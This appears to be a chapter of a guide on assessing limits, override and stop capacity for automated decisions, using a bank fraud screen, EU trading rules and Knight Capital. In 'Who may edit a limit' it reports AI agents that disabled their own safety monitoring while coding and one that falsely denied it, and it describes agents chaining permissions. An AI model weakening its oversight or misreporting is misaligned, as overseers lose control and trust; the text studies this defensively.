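Testers should try to get around limits as well as exceed them. The bank's fixed rule holds any payment above £10,000 to a new recipient. A tester could send £1 first, so that the recipient is no longer new, and then send £25,000. If the second payment goes through, the bank should count everything the customer sends to that recipient in the first month towards the limit.

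A limit that has never blocked anything needs a test too. An empty log could mean that the system never came near the limit or that nobody connected the limit to the live system.

### Who may edit a limit

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which AI agents running on its models weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing other work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent suppressed monitoring notifications and another removed monitoring from a program. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor.

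OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Two incidents are weak evidence of how often agents do this, but they show that an agent can get past a safeguard without anyone attacking the system or telling the agent to misbehave.

The agents were able to change the monitoring, and an assessor can act on that without settling why they did it. The bank should ensure that no system can edit its own limits, monitoring or logs, and the assessor should treat such access as a fault even if the system has never used it. In the earlier record of powers, for example, an administrator had given the alert-sorting agent a general service account. If that account can also write to the settings database, the agent can change the holding score, although nobody at the bank meant to allow it.

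Clearer instructions would help, but the agent would still have to interpret what counts as permission. The software should change a limit only after checking that a named person has separately approved the change. An instruction to "clean up the alerts" would then have no effect on monitoring, however the agent interpreted it. One of OpenAI's agents gave a false account of what it had done, so evidence that monitoring is still on has to come from a source the agent cannot write to.

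This separation is harder for an agent that repairs software, because the agent needs permission to change code that often includes the monitoring. The bank could keep its monitoring in a separate program under a different login. The agent would sometimes have to wait for a person to update that program, but that delay seems reasonable.

People should not have sole control over the limits on their own work either. Rombach and colleagues note that in drug manufacturing, the person who investigates a fault may not approve the remedy. At the bank, a head of fraud under pressure to reduce complaints might be tempted to lower the cap on holds. Any change to a limit should need a second signature. A firm could require one only for loosening a limit, but in payment screening it isn't clear which changes loosen it, because a lower cap on holds protects honest customers from delays and also lets more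 fraud through.

### What the system may do without asking

Limits written one at a time leave gaps between them. A bank may have rules about large payments and long holds but none about, say, freezing a customer's card. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, start instead from everything a system is able to do and remove actions in two steps. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander and call the scheme *bounded decision authority*. In slightly simplified notation:

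D′ = C(D)

E = A(D′)

D is the set of all actions open to the system. The first filter, C, removes the prohibited actions and leaves D′. The second filter, A, removes the actions that the system is not authorised to take in the present context, given its role and the risk, and leaves E. The system may take any action in E without asking. It must ask a person before taking an action that is in D′ but not in E, and it may not take an action outside D′ even with a person's approval.

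For the payment screen and its agent, the two filters might sort actions as follows.

| Action | Prohibited? | Authorised in this context? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release £60 to someone the customer has paid before | No | Yes | The system releases it |
| Release £25,000 to a new recipient | No | No | A person decides |
| Hold a suspicious payment for up to a day | No | Yes | The system holds it |
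| Hold it for longer than a day | No | No | A person decides |
| Close an account | No | No | A person decides |
| Change its own holding score | Yes | – | The software refuses |

The second filter depends on circumstances. Once the screen has held 300 payments in an hour, for example, it may not hold another, and the next suspicious payment goes to a person. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would let a system's authority shrink immediately after a violation but grow only with documented human approval.

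Releasing a payment is harder to undo than holding one, although customers complain mostly about holds. Safin and Balta put payments in their highest category of agency, for actions that are costly to reverse, and pending records in the category below. They point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approved it. A person's signature on a £25,000 release doesn't make the money easier to recover. The bank cannot ask someone about all 48,000 daily releases, so it has to use the amount and recipient to choose which ones need a person's approval.

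Sending a decision to a person also delays the customer's payment. Suppose a customer sends a £25,000 house deposit on Friday evening and the reviewers return on Monday. By waiting for them, the screen follows the rule about large payments but breaks the rule against holding a payment for more than a day without a staff member's agreement. Both rules are sensible, but the bank can follow both only if it has a reviewer at weekends. An assessor who tests one limit at a time won't notice the conflict.

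Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody intended. The alert-sorting agent isn't allowed to close accounts, but it may be able to send requests to a customer-service agent that is. If the second agent treats the request as if it came from staff, the first agent can in effect close accounts. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list such chains of permissions, each valid on its own, among the failures that checks on single components miss. The assessor should follow a request through every system that can act on it.

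The filters work only if every important action passes through a point where software can refuse it. The paper assumes this, but the bank's general service account would violate the assumption if it allowed the agent to write directly to the customer database. Its authors have not tested the scheme in a bank, and they say the paper is not evidence that Santander uses it. Their proposed trial would measure violations against drawbacks such as customer delays and extra work for staff. Until someone runs that trial, the scheme is mainly useful to an assessor because it requires the bank to decide in advance what should happen for every action the system can take.

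### When every part complies and the result discriminates

All the limits so far apply to single actions or to counts of actions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues are mainly concerned with a harm that such limits can miss, in which the institution treats one group of customers worse even though every component passes its own check.

Their example is credit. Some applicants have a *thin file*, meaning that lenders have little information about them, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is uncertain. A cautious component subtracts something for the uncertainty. Leaving out random error:

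score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is how cautious the component is. In the simulation, applicants with full files and those with thin files are equally creditworthy, but the uncertainty is 0.30 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. Suppose the component approves scores above 0.4, and one applicant from each group has an estimate of 0.8. When λ is 0.3, the applicant with the full file scores 0.71 and the one with the thin file scores about 0.61, so both get the loan. When λ is 1, they score 0.50 and 0.15, and only the applicant with the full file gets it.

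The check on each component tests whether two applicants with the same score in the same context get the same decision. They always do, so every component passes.

The authors simulated 200 such components over 400 steps and repeated the simulation 20 times. All the components became more cautious in response to the same signal about losses. The gap in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, about eight times the authors' 5-point limit, but no check failed. In a second version, a monitor tracked the overall gap, and whenever it exceeded 5 points, the simulation reduced the authority of some components and corrected the behaviour of the others. The gap then stayed at about 5.2 points.

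The 41-point figure means little outside the simulation, because the authors built in the growing caution. The corrections also worked under ideal conditions, with immediate and exact knowledge of the gap. The authors say that the effect sizes will not carry over to real lending and that the containment rule is idealised.

The title's claim also calls for caution because each component in this simulation discriminates on its own. An auditor who compared the two groups' approval rates for any one component would have found the gap without examining all 200 together. The components passed because the check tested consistency, which any fixed cut-off satisfies. The simulation is better evidence against that kind of check than for a harm that exists only in combination.

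Such harms can occur, though. Suppose a bank has three separate checks that can each hold a payment: a fraud model, a device check and a list of suspicious recipients. Each holds 1% of payments from long-standing customers and 2% from customers who opened an account recently. The bank allows a gap of 1 percentage point for each check, so all three comply. If the checks hold payments independently, the bank holds 3.0% of payments from long-standing customers (1 − 0.99³) and 5.9% from new ones (1 − 0.98³). The combined gap is 2.9 points, nearly three times what the bank allows for each check.

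If the three checks mostly held the same payments, the combined gap would be closer to 1 point. Nobody can tell from the three compliance reports whether they did. The bank has to compare the final outcomes of each group's payments, and someone has to be responsible for that comparison, because none of the three teams can see the whole effect.

### The rules for algorithmic trading

Financial markets have the most developed legal model for limits on automated decisions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out the controls investment firms need when algorithms place their orders.

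Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes, and how many trading venues it uses. Every order must then pass automatic checks. Price collars block or cancel orders priced outside a set range, and other checks limit each order's value and size and the number of messages the firm sends. The collars must apply both to each order and over a period of time, which makes it harder to get around them by splitting a large order into small ones.

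The firm also needs a throttle that counts how often an algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member switches it back on. The throttle is meant to prevent the kind of runaway trading that crippled the American firm Knight Capital in 2012.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. They must receive an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. A "kill functionality" must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm has to know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty program.

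The regulation lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it. The exception doesn't raise the limit for the next order. This is a good rule to copy, because a bank that raises a limit to let one payment through may forget to lower it again.

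The regulation also requires the firm to record every material change to its trading software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it. The payment bank could not meet this standard because nine people share the login that changed the holding score. A firm that lets clients trade through its market access must be the only party able to change the limits on those clients' orders, so clients cannot loosen their own limits. This separation was missing in OpenAI's incidents.

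The regulation, which covers machines that trade in fractions of a second, also requires each firm to assess its own systems, controls and governance every year. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit, if the firm has it, examines the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If the payment screen's busiest day in that period had 80,000 payments, the equivalent test would use 160,000 to check whether the hold counter and the review queue still worked.

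The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it examined had adequate controls on orders before trading. Many firms ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Some firms, however, had not clearly documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Some self-assessments left out subjects such as outsourced IT. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests.

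The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, confirms that the regulator used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, with two of the firms it reviewed. The review relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. A judgement that controls are "adequate" is therefore based mostly on how the firms described them.

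Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, and national authorities examined pre-trade controls in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). But national supervisors differed in how they oversaw those controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and ESMA (2026) announced a briefing in February to bring their approaches closer together.

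CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that ESMA's briefing is not binding. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that the briefing asks firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing also gives guidance on *hard blocks*, which stop an order, and *soft blocks*, which a trader can override after a warning. An assessor should record a soft block as a condition under which the system must ask a person, because its effectiveness depends on that person's attention.

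Even such detailed rules leave the firm to choose most of the numbers. The regulation requires a maximum order value but doesn't set the amount, so a firm can comply with a maximum ten times larger than any sensible order, which would prevent very little. The same goes for the bank's limit of 300 holds an hour. The assessor should ask how the bank arrived at that figure and how close the screen came to it in the busiest hour of the past six months.

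### What other fields can copy

Much of this applies to other systems. Any firm can put limits outside the model, log who changes them, assign monitoring to someone independent, and restrict each exception to a single case. The table shows where payment screening differs from trading.

| Trading rule | Nearest equivalent in payment screening | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | A person decides on large payments to new recipients | Very little, since the bank knows the amount |
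| Throttle on repeated trades | No automatic holds after 300 in an hour | Suspicious payments keep arriving and someone must deal with them |
| Alert within five seconds | Alert when the number of holds jumps | Staff learn that holds have risen, but not whether they are wrong |
| Cancelling unexecuted orders | Releasing or returning held payments | Payments already released have gone |

The five-second standard is less demanding than it looks, because the screen handles only about three payments in that time. The bank's bigger problem is that it has no reference for checking a hold, whereas a trading firm can compare each order with the current market price and see at once when something is badly wrong.

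Unfairness is even harder to limit. Software can check the amount of a payment before releasing it, but unfairness between groups shows up only across many decisions, and to detect it the firm needs to know who belongs to which group. The bank knows when each customer opened an account, but it may hold no data on ethnicity.

Small firms may not make enough decisions to compare. Suppose an employer screens 200 applicants a month, 100 from each of two groups, and shortlists 20 from one and 14 from the other. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The payment screen makes enough decisions to reveal a difference in hold rates within a day, but a higher rate for new customers might reflect more fraud against them. To find out, the bank has to investigate which holds were mistakes, which takes much longer.

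An automatic fairness limit could also do harm. If the software released more payments from one ethnic group whenever a gap appeared, it would be treating individual customers differently because of their ethnicity, which may itself be unlawful. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover principles such as dignity, which are hard to measure.

Trading law's rules on market manipulation are a better precedent for fairness limits than its price collars, because manipulation, like unfairness, depends on patterns across many decisions. The regulation requires firms to run a system that monitors all their orders, and doesn't expect software to block manipulation within seconds. The system must be able to replay past trading and must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. Staff then compare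 each alert with the firm's other trading and report suspicious cases.

A bank could treat a gap between groups in the same way. An alert the next morning would start an investigation with a deadline, and a named manager would have to decide whether to change the screen. The bank could still use automatic blocks based on things the software can measure before it acts, such as the amount of a payment or the number of holds in an hour.

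## Measuring the capacity to override and stop the system

Automatic blocks catch only the problems that the bank knew how to measure beforehand. When something else goes wrong, a person has to notice it, decide what to do and act while the payment screen keeps running. The bank's record of powers lists who may do this, but the assessor still has to measure whether those people could act in time and how often they step in when they should.

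### Reversing, correcting and stopping

Override covers three capacities, and a bank can be good at one and hopeless at another.

| Capacity | In the payment screen | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing one decision | A reviewer releases a customer's rent payment | Minutes available for each case, and the share of mistakes that reviewers catch |
| Correcting the running system | The fraud team raises the holding score or restores last month's model | Time from the first bad decision to the correction, and whether the correction worked |
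| Stopping the system with a working fallback | The bank disconnects the screen and checks payments against fixed rules instead | Time to stop, payments decided after the order to stop, and how long the fallback can cope |

The *fallback* is whatever does the work once the system has stopped. A bank may have excellent reviewers but no fallback, while another may be able to disconnect its screening system within a minute but have reviewers who approve everything they see.

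Reviewers see only the payments that the screen holds, so if it starts releasing fraudulent ones, the bank can limit the damage only by correcting or stopping the system.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time from systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is exercising real-time oversight, while a designer who notices the system's accuracy drifting across many scans and retrains it is exercising systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Their definition of real-time oversight includes both overriding single outputs and halting the system. An assessor should test these two abilities separately because they usually require different people and permissions.

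Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is demanding but useful. A bank that reports only that it has 20 trained reviewers and a stop button has not shown how far they reduce harm.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), those people should be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of their own tendency to trust it, disregard or override its outputs, and interrupt it. The Act describes a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

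A factory robot has an obvious safe state, which is to stand still. A payment-screening system has no obvious safe state, because releasing every payment lets fraud through and holding every payment leaves people without their wages. The bank therefore has to define one before anyone stops the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a time limit for stopping. These duties do not cover the bank's fraud screen, but their wording is a sensible starting point for any continuous system.

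The EU's Platform Work Directive covers delivery riders, drivers and others who get work through an app. Under Article 10, a platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems effectively. These people must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for using it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

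At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or ceasing to use it. These evaluations could catch gradual harms that no single appeal would reveal, but the driver who loses £416 a year to a slightly worse ranking could lose £832 before the platform has to do one.

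EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an assessor has to check whether the relevant country has passed its law and what protection it gives reviewers.

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence, of which capacity is the easiest to quantify.

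### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a proper review of a held payment takes six minutes. The reviewer reads the customer's payment history, looks up the recipient and sometimes rings the customer. The daily workload is then:

2,000 payments × 6 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours

A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on cases can handle 70, so the bank needs about 29 reviewers on duty to cover 2,000 cases a day. If it has only five, each gets 400 cases and can spend 63 seconds on each. In that time, a reviewer may recognise the name of a customer's landlord but can't ring anybody.

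Twenty-nine reviewers is a minimum. The screen runs every day, so covering a whole week takes 40 people on 35-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Payments arrive unevenly, so a team that can just manage an average day will fall behind on a busy one. The workload also grows when the system gets worse. The provider's update in the earlier example raised daily holds from 2,000 to 2,500, which would require 36 reviewers, and all 500 extra holds were mistakes that someone needed to catch.

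The backlog is enough to make the five reviewers hurry, even if no manager tells them to. If they spend six minutes on each case, they clear 350 cases on the first day and leave 1,650 customers waiting, and another 2,000 holds start to arrive the next morning.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, a rule that reviewers do no other work while reviewing, and compulsory breaks for those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and warns against using it as a formal compliance test, but a bank can use its items too. If each review takes six minutes, the maximum would be 70 cases per shift, or seven hours of reviewing.

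The six-minute figure should itself be measured. The assessor can give experienced staff a sample of holds with no time limit, see how long they need to reach the right answer, and compare those times with the live log. If a live review typically takes 40 seconds, that would suggest most reviewers are confirming the screen's result.

An overloaded reviewer may also use another automated tool to do the work. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a September report by 404 Media about contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's chatbot. The company behind the work had fired several of them for using AI to do the grading. If the bank's reviewers did the same, its log would still record a human decision, so the assessor should find out which other tools they use.

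Hiring more reviewers isn't always the right answer. In its checklist, the EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm to be badly designed, and says an organisation should not put it into production. That seems right for a system that decides benefit claims, but it is a little strict for a fraud screen, which is partly meant to pick out doubtful payments for a person to examine. Even so, if a quarter of the holds are mistakes, the bank should compare the cost of 29 reviewers with the cost of a better model.

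### The time it takes to stop

For correcting or stopping the system, time matters more than headcount. If a fault produces wrong decisions at a steady rate, then:

harm = wrong decisions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to carry out)

Suppose a supplier changes how it codes the recipient's country, and the screen starts wrongly holding 20% of all payments. About 35 payments arrive each minute, and it wrongly holds about seven of them. If the bank takes 90 minutes to stop it, the screen will have processed 3,125 payments and wrongly held payments from about 625 customers. The 90 minutes might break down as follows.

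| Stage | Minutes | Payments wrongly held |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: the call centre notices a run of complaints | 60 | 417 |
| Decide: the duty manager tries to reach the chief operating officer | 20 | 139 |
| Carry out: an engineer disconnects the screen | 10 | 69 |
| Total | 90 | 625 |

A better stop button shortens only the stage in the third row. Reducing that stage from ten minutes to one would spare about 60 customers, while halving the detection time would spare about 208. These figures assume an average flow of payments. If the fault occurred when payments arrive twice as fast, the total would be 1,250.

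The bank's cap of 300 holds an hour would help detect the fault. The fault adds about 417 holds an hour to the usual 83, so the screen would reach the cap after 36 minutes. Later suspicious payments would go to a person, and those customers would still have to wait. But an alert when the screen reached the cap would arrive 24 minutes before the call centre noticed anything, and acting on it would spare about 167 customers the wait.

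The bank can speed up the decision to stop by making most of it in advance. For example, it could authorise the duty manager to stop the screen whenever it reaches the cap and a quick check of 20 holds finds more than five obvious mistakes. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators pause or halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. That protection matters because an unnecessary stop is easier to trace to someone than a failure to stop sooner.

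An automatic stop would be even faster, but a fraudster who discovered the trigger could set it off and then attack the fallback, which is probably weaker than the screen.

The fallback needs as much attention as the stop. A trading firm can use its kill functionality to cancel its unexecuted orders and then stop trading, but a bank can't stop making payments. If it held every payment while the screen was off, 2,083 payments would join the queue every hour, and each hour's payments would take 208 hours of work to review. Checking payments against a short list of fixed rules or returning to the previous version of the model is more realistic. However, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warns in its June 2026 draft guidance that recovery and rollback can be difficult or impossible for some forms of AI.

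A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. If the supplier's new country coding caused the original fault, and the fixed rules also use the recipient's country, the bank will stop the screen but still hold the wrong payments.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The firm took about 45 minutes to bring the software under control. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order that fined the firm $12 million.

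| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs new code on the eight servers that route its orders. A technician misses one server, and no second technician checks the work. |
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to send emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending a continuous stream of unwanted orders. |
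| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | Staff look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the fault spreads to those as well. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The unwanted orders stop. |

"Power Peg" was an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg. The new code then reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. The seven updated servers processed the signal correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold.

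The router sent millions of its own orders while processing only 212 customer orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although it did not build up evenly and depended partly on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

Knight's detection failed first. The firm received warning emails 89 minutes before the market opened, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. An assessor who checked only whether the system produced warnings would have missed this failure.

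Knight made the problem worse by removing the new version, a natural reaction when trouble starts on launch day, because this restored the dangerous code on seven more servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem during live trading. With a rehearsed stop, staff could have halted trading before looking for the cause. If it is unclear why a system is failing and the fallback works, stopping the system is usually safer than trying to correct it.

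This case involved one firm, 14 years ago, and no AI. It is relevant because, for any system that acts faster than people can investigate, the total harm depends on how fast the system does harm and how long it takes to stop. The payment screen in the example would do harm much more slowly, wrongly holding about seven payments a minute, and the bank could undo most of those holds the same day.

### Why staff rarely change the result

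At Knight, people tried to intervene and made things worse. When staff review individual decisions, the more common problem is that they hardly ever intervene.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, based on details such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person could get. Advisers could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

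In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS explains why advisers' power to override the system was of little use. Advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The system presented its results in a way that made it hard to tell whether they suited the client. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

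The low rate of changes doesn't by itself prove that the advisers were wrong to leave the categories as they were. Nobody independently established how many people were in the wrong category, so we can't calculate what share of the mistakes the advisers caught. But if some managers prohibited changes, the low rate is also little evidence that the algorithm was accurate.

The Polish case illustrates one of a dozen assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers false, namely that operators have suitable means to override the system. Others are that automation does not influence a person's judgment, that explanations reliably improve oversight, and that people will know what to do when the system fails. The EDPS supports these criticisms with experiments as well as scandals:

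- In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.
- In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Wrong recommendations that came with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate.
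- The European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The participants showed no tendency to follow the fair advice more than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

More training would probably help with the mammograms, but less with the recruiters and lenders, who may have understood the advice. The EDPS cites Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on the last of these. Staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without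 a proper review.

Ben Green draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three kinds are flawed because the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not be using.

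Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. Its proposal would then need democratic review before the agency could go ahead. Applied to the bank, this would mean testing whether reviewers catch the screen's mistakes before the bank relies on those reviewers.

Most of Green's evidence concerns people who review individual recommendations, such as a judge who is shown a defendant's risk score. It gives little reason to doubt that a person can recognise a sudden, large increase in wrongful holds and switch a system off. The case against human review is therefore strongest when reviewers are expected to reverse single decisions, and policymakers should be careful about extending it to correcting or stopping a system.

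### Doubts among financial regulators

In 2026, bank supervisors began to express similar doubts in public. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person in the loop. In June, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a central bankers' conference that firms probably could not have a person oversee everything an agent does (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Reuters saw this as a possible change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

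In *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down*, Jakubowski (2026) reported in February that firms had also told the Bank they considered existing controls under strain as agents moved into core processes. Firms know their workloads best, but they pay the reviewers, so their testimony deserves some caution.

Arithmetic supports Breeden's point in the case of the payment screen. If a person had to spend six minutes on every payment, the bank would need 5,000 hours of review a day, or about 714 people. Better training or screen design would not make that practical.

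The officials still see a role for human control. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A person might still decide when to use them, but would be overseeing the market instead of approving trades.

The FSB's June draft similarly listed the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a misconception that weakens oversight. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* took the draft as a sign that human review was reaching its limits. However, the final October guidance called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must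 ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans. A reviewer who expects an agent to make the same mistakes as a colleague may well miss its actual errors.

A case study in the FSB draft shows another way to use scarce reviewers. A large international bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and the fraud team must approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Because the bank processes millions of payments a day, an hour spent reviewing one rule may influence far more decisions than an hour spent on ten held payments, but a bad approval also does far more damage. The draft says the agent helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year, but it doesn't mention how many proposals the team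 rejected, so we can't tell how much the approvals contributed.

Defenders of human review respond that it mostly fails because organisations design it badly. DLA Piper describes reviewers with limited time, information and authority, who may have to justify disagreeing with the system more thoroughly than agreeing with it. A firm can change these conditions. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works, because without such assessment, oversight could make matters worse for the people affected.

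Airport security offers the best working model of such an assessment. Software inserts realistic images of weapons and other threats into the X-rays of ordinary luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed each one. The EDPS recommends this approach because people lose vigilance when real errors are rare, but it gives no figures for how much the approach improves detection. Gaube and colleagues, who want to make oversight work, concede that researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which it does.

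Better design can therefore plausibly fix the review of 2,000 held payments if there are enough staff, and drills can make a stop faster. The assessor can test whether they have done so at a particular bank.

### Testing the people and the stop

Before a stop drill, the bank should write down how many minutes it expects to take to detect a fault, decide to stop the system and stop it. The assessor then compares this prediction with the actual time.

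1. The assessor picks a time without telling the fraud team. At least one drill a year should take place at night or at a weekend. One senior manager knows about it and can cancel it if a real emergency occurs.
2. Engineers run a copy of the screen on recorded payments, introduce a fault, and connect the copy to the dashboards that staff normally watch. The clock starts at the first wrong hold.
3. An observer records when someone notices, when someone with authority decides, and when the copy actually stops.
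4. The observer counts the payments that the copy decided after the order to stop.
5. The fallback handles the same payments for as long as a real repair might take, and the observer measures the backlog.
6. Engineers restart the screen, and the assessor checks which model version and threshold it comes back with.

A test on a date the bank knew in advance would probably show the bank at its best, as with the air pollution monitors that Zou studied.

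A test on a copy can't show that the live connection works, so the bank should also stop the real screen for five minutes at a quiet hour. At the average rate, about 174 payments would go through the fallback in that time, and fewer at night. If the provider runs the model, the contract must require it to take part. The bank may also need a way to disconnect without having to reach the provider first.

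The assessor should pay most attention to the slowest drill. Suppose three drills take 35, 50 and 140 minutes. The average is 75 minutes, but a fault that wrongly holds 20% of payments would affect about 972 customers in 140 minutes. If the slowest drill took place on a Saturday night, the bank has learned that it is vulnerable then.

The assessor can test reviewers by slipping 50 invented wrongful holds into their queue each month, using fictional customers so that nobody's money is delayed. If the reviewers release 30 of them, they catch about 60% of such mistakes, give or take 14 percentage points. Reviewing the 50 cases takes only five hours. The assessor should also plant some convincing frauds, since a reviewer who released every payment would get a perfect score on the wrongful holds. The EDPS checklist adds that the organisation should measure speed as well as accuracy, and run such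 exercises only when they don't harm individuals or the operators' performance.

The planted cases must look like real ones. If they all involve customers called Test, reviewers will recognize them and score well, but their scores won't measure how well they catch real mistakes. The planted cases should also be fairly rare, because a reviewer who meets a planted mistake every ten minutes will be more alert than usual.

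The assessor can use these results to interpret the *override rate*, the share of decisions that reviewers change. As DLA Piper points out, a very low rate can reflect either an accurate system or reviewers who rely on it too much. The table shows three ways the payment reviewers could reach the same 2% rate, or 40 releases out of 2,000 holds.

| Situation | Wrongful holds | Wrongful holds released | Correct holds released | Share of mistakes caught |
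|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate screen, careful reviewers | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Poor screen, deferential reviewers | 500 | 40 | 0 | 8% |
| Poor screen, reviewers choosing at random | 500 | 10 | 30 | 2% |

Regulators can use the planted errors, but not the override rate, to tell these situations apart. Of 50 planted wrongful holds, the careful reviewers would release about 48, the deferential ones four and the random ones one. According to an audit mentioned by the EDPS, Spanish police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases when using Viogén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. Without a similar test, that figure could mean either that the software is good or that the officers are passive.

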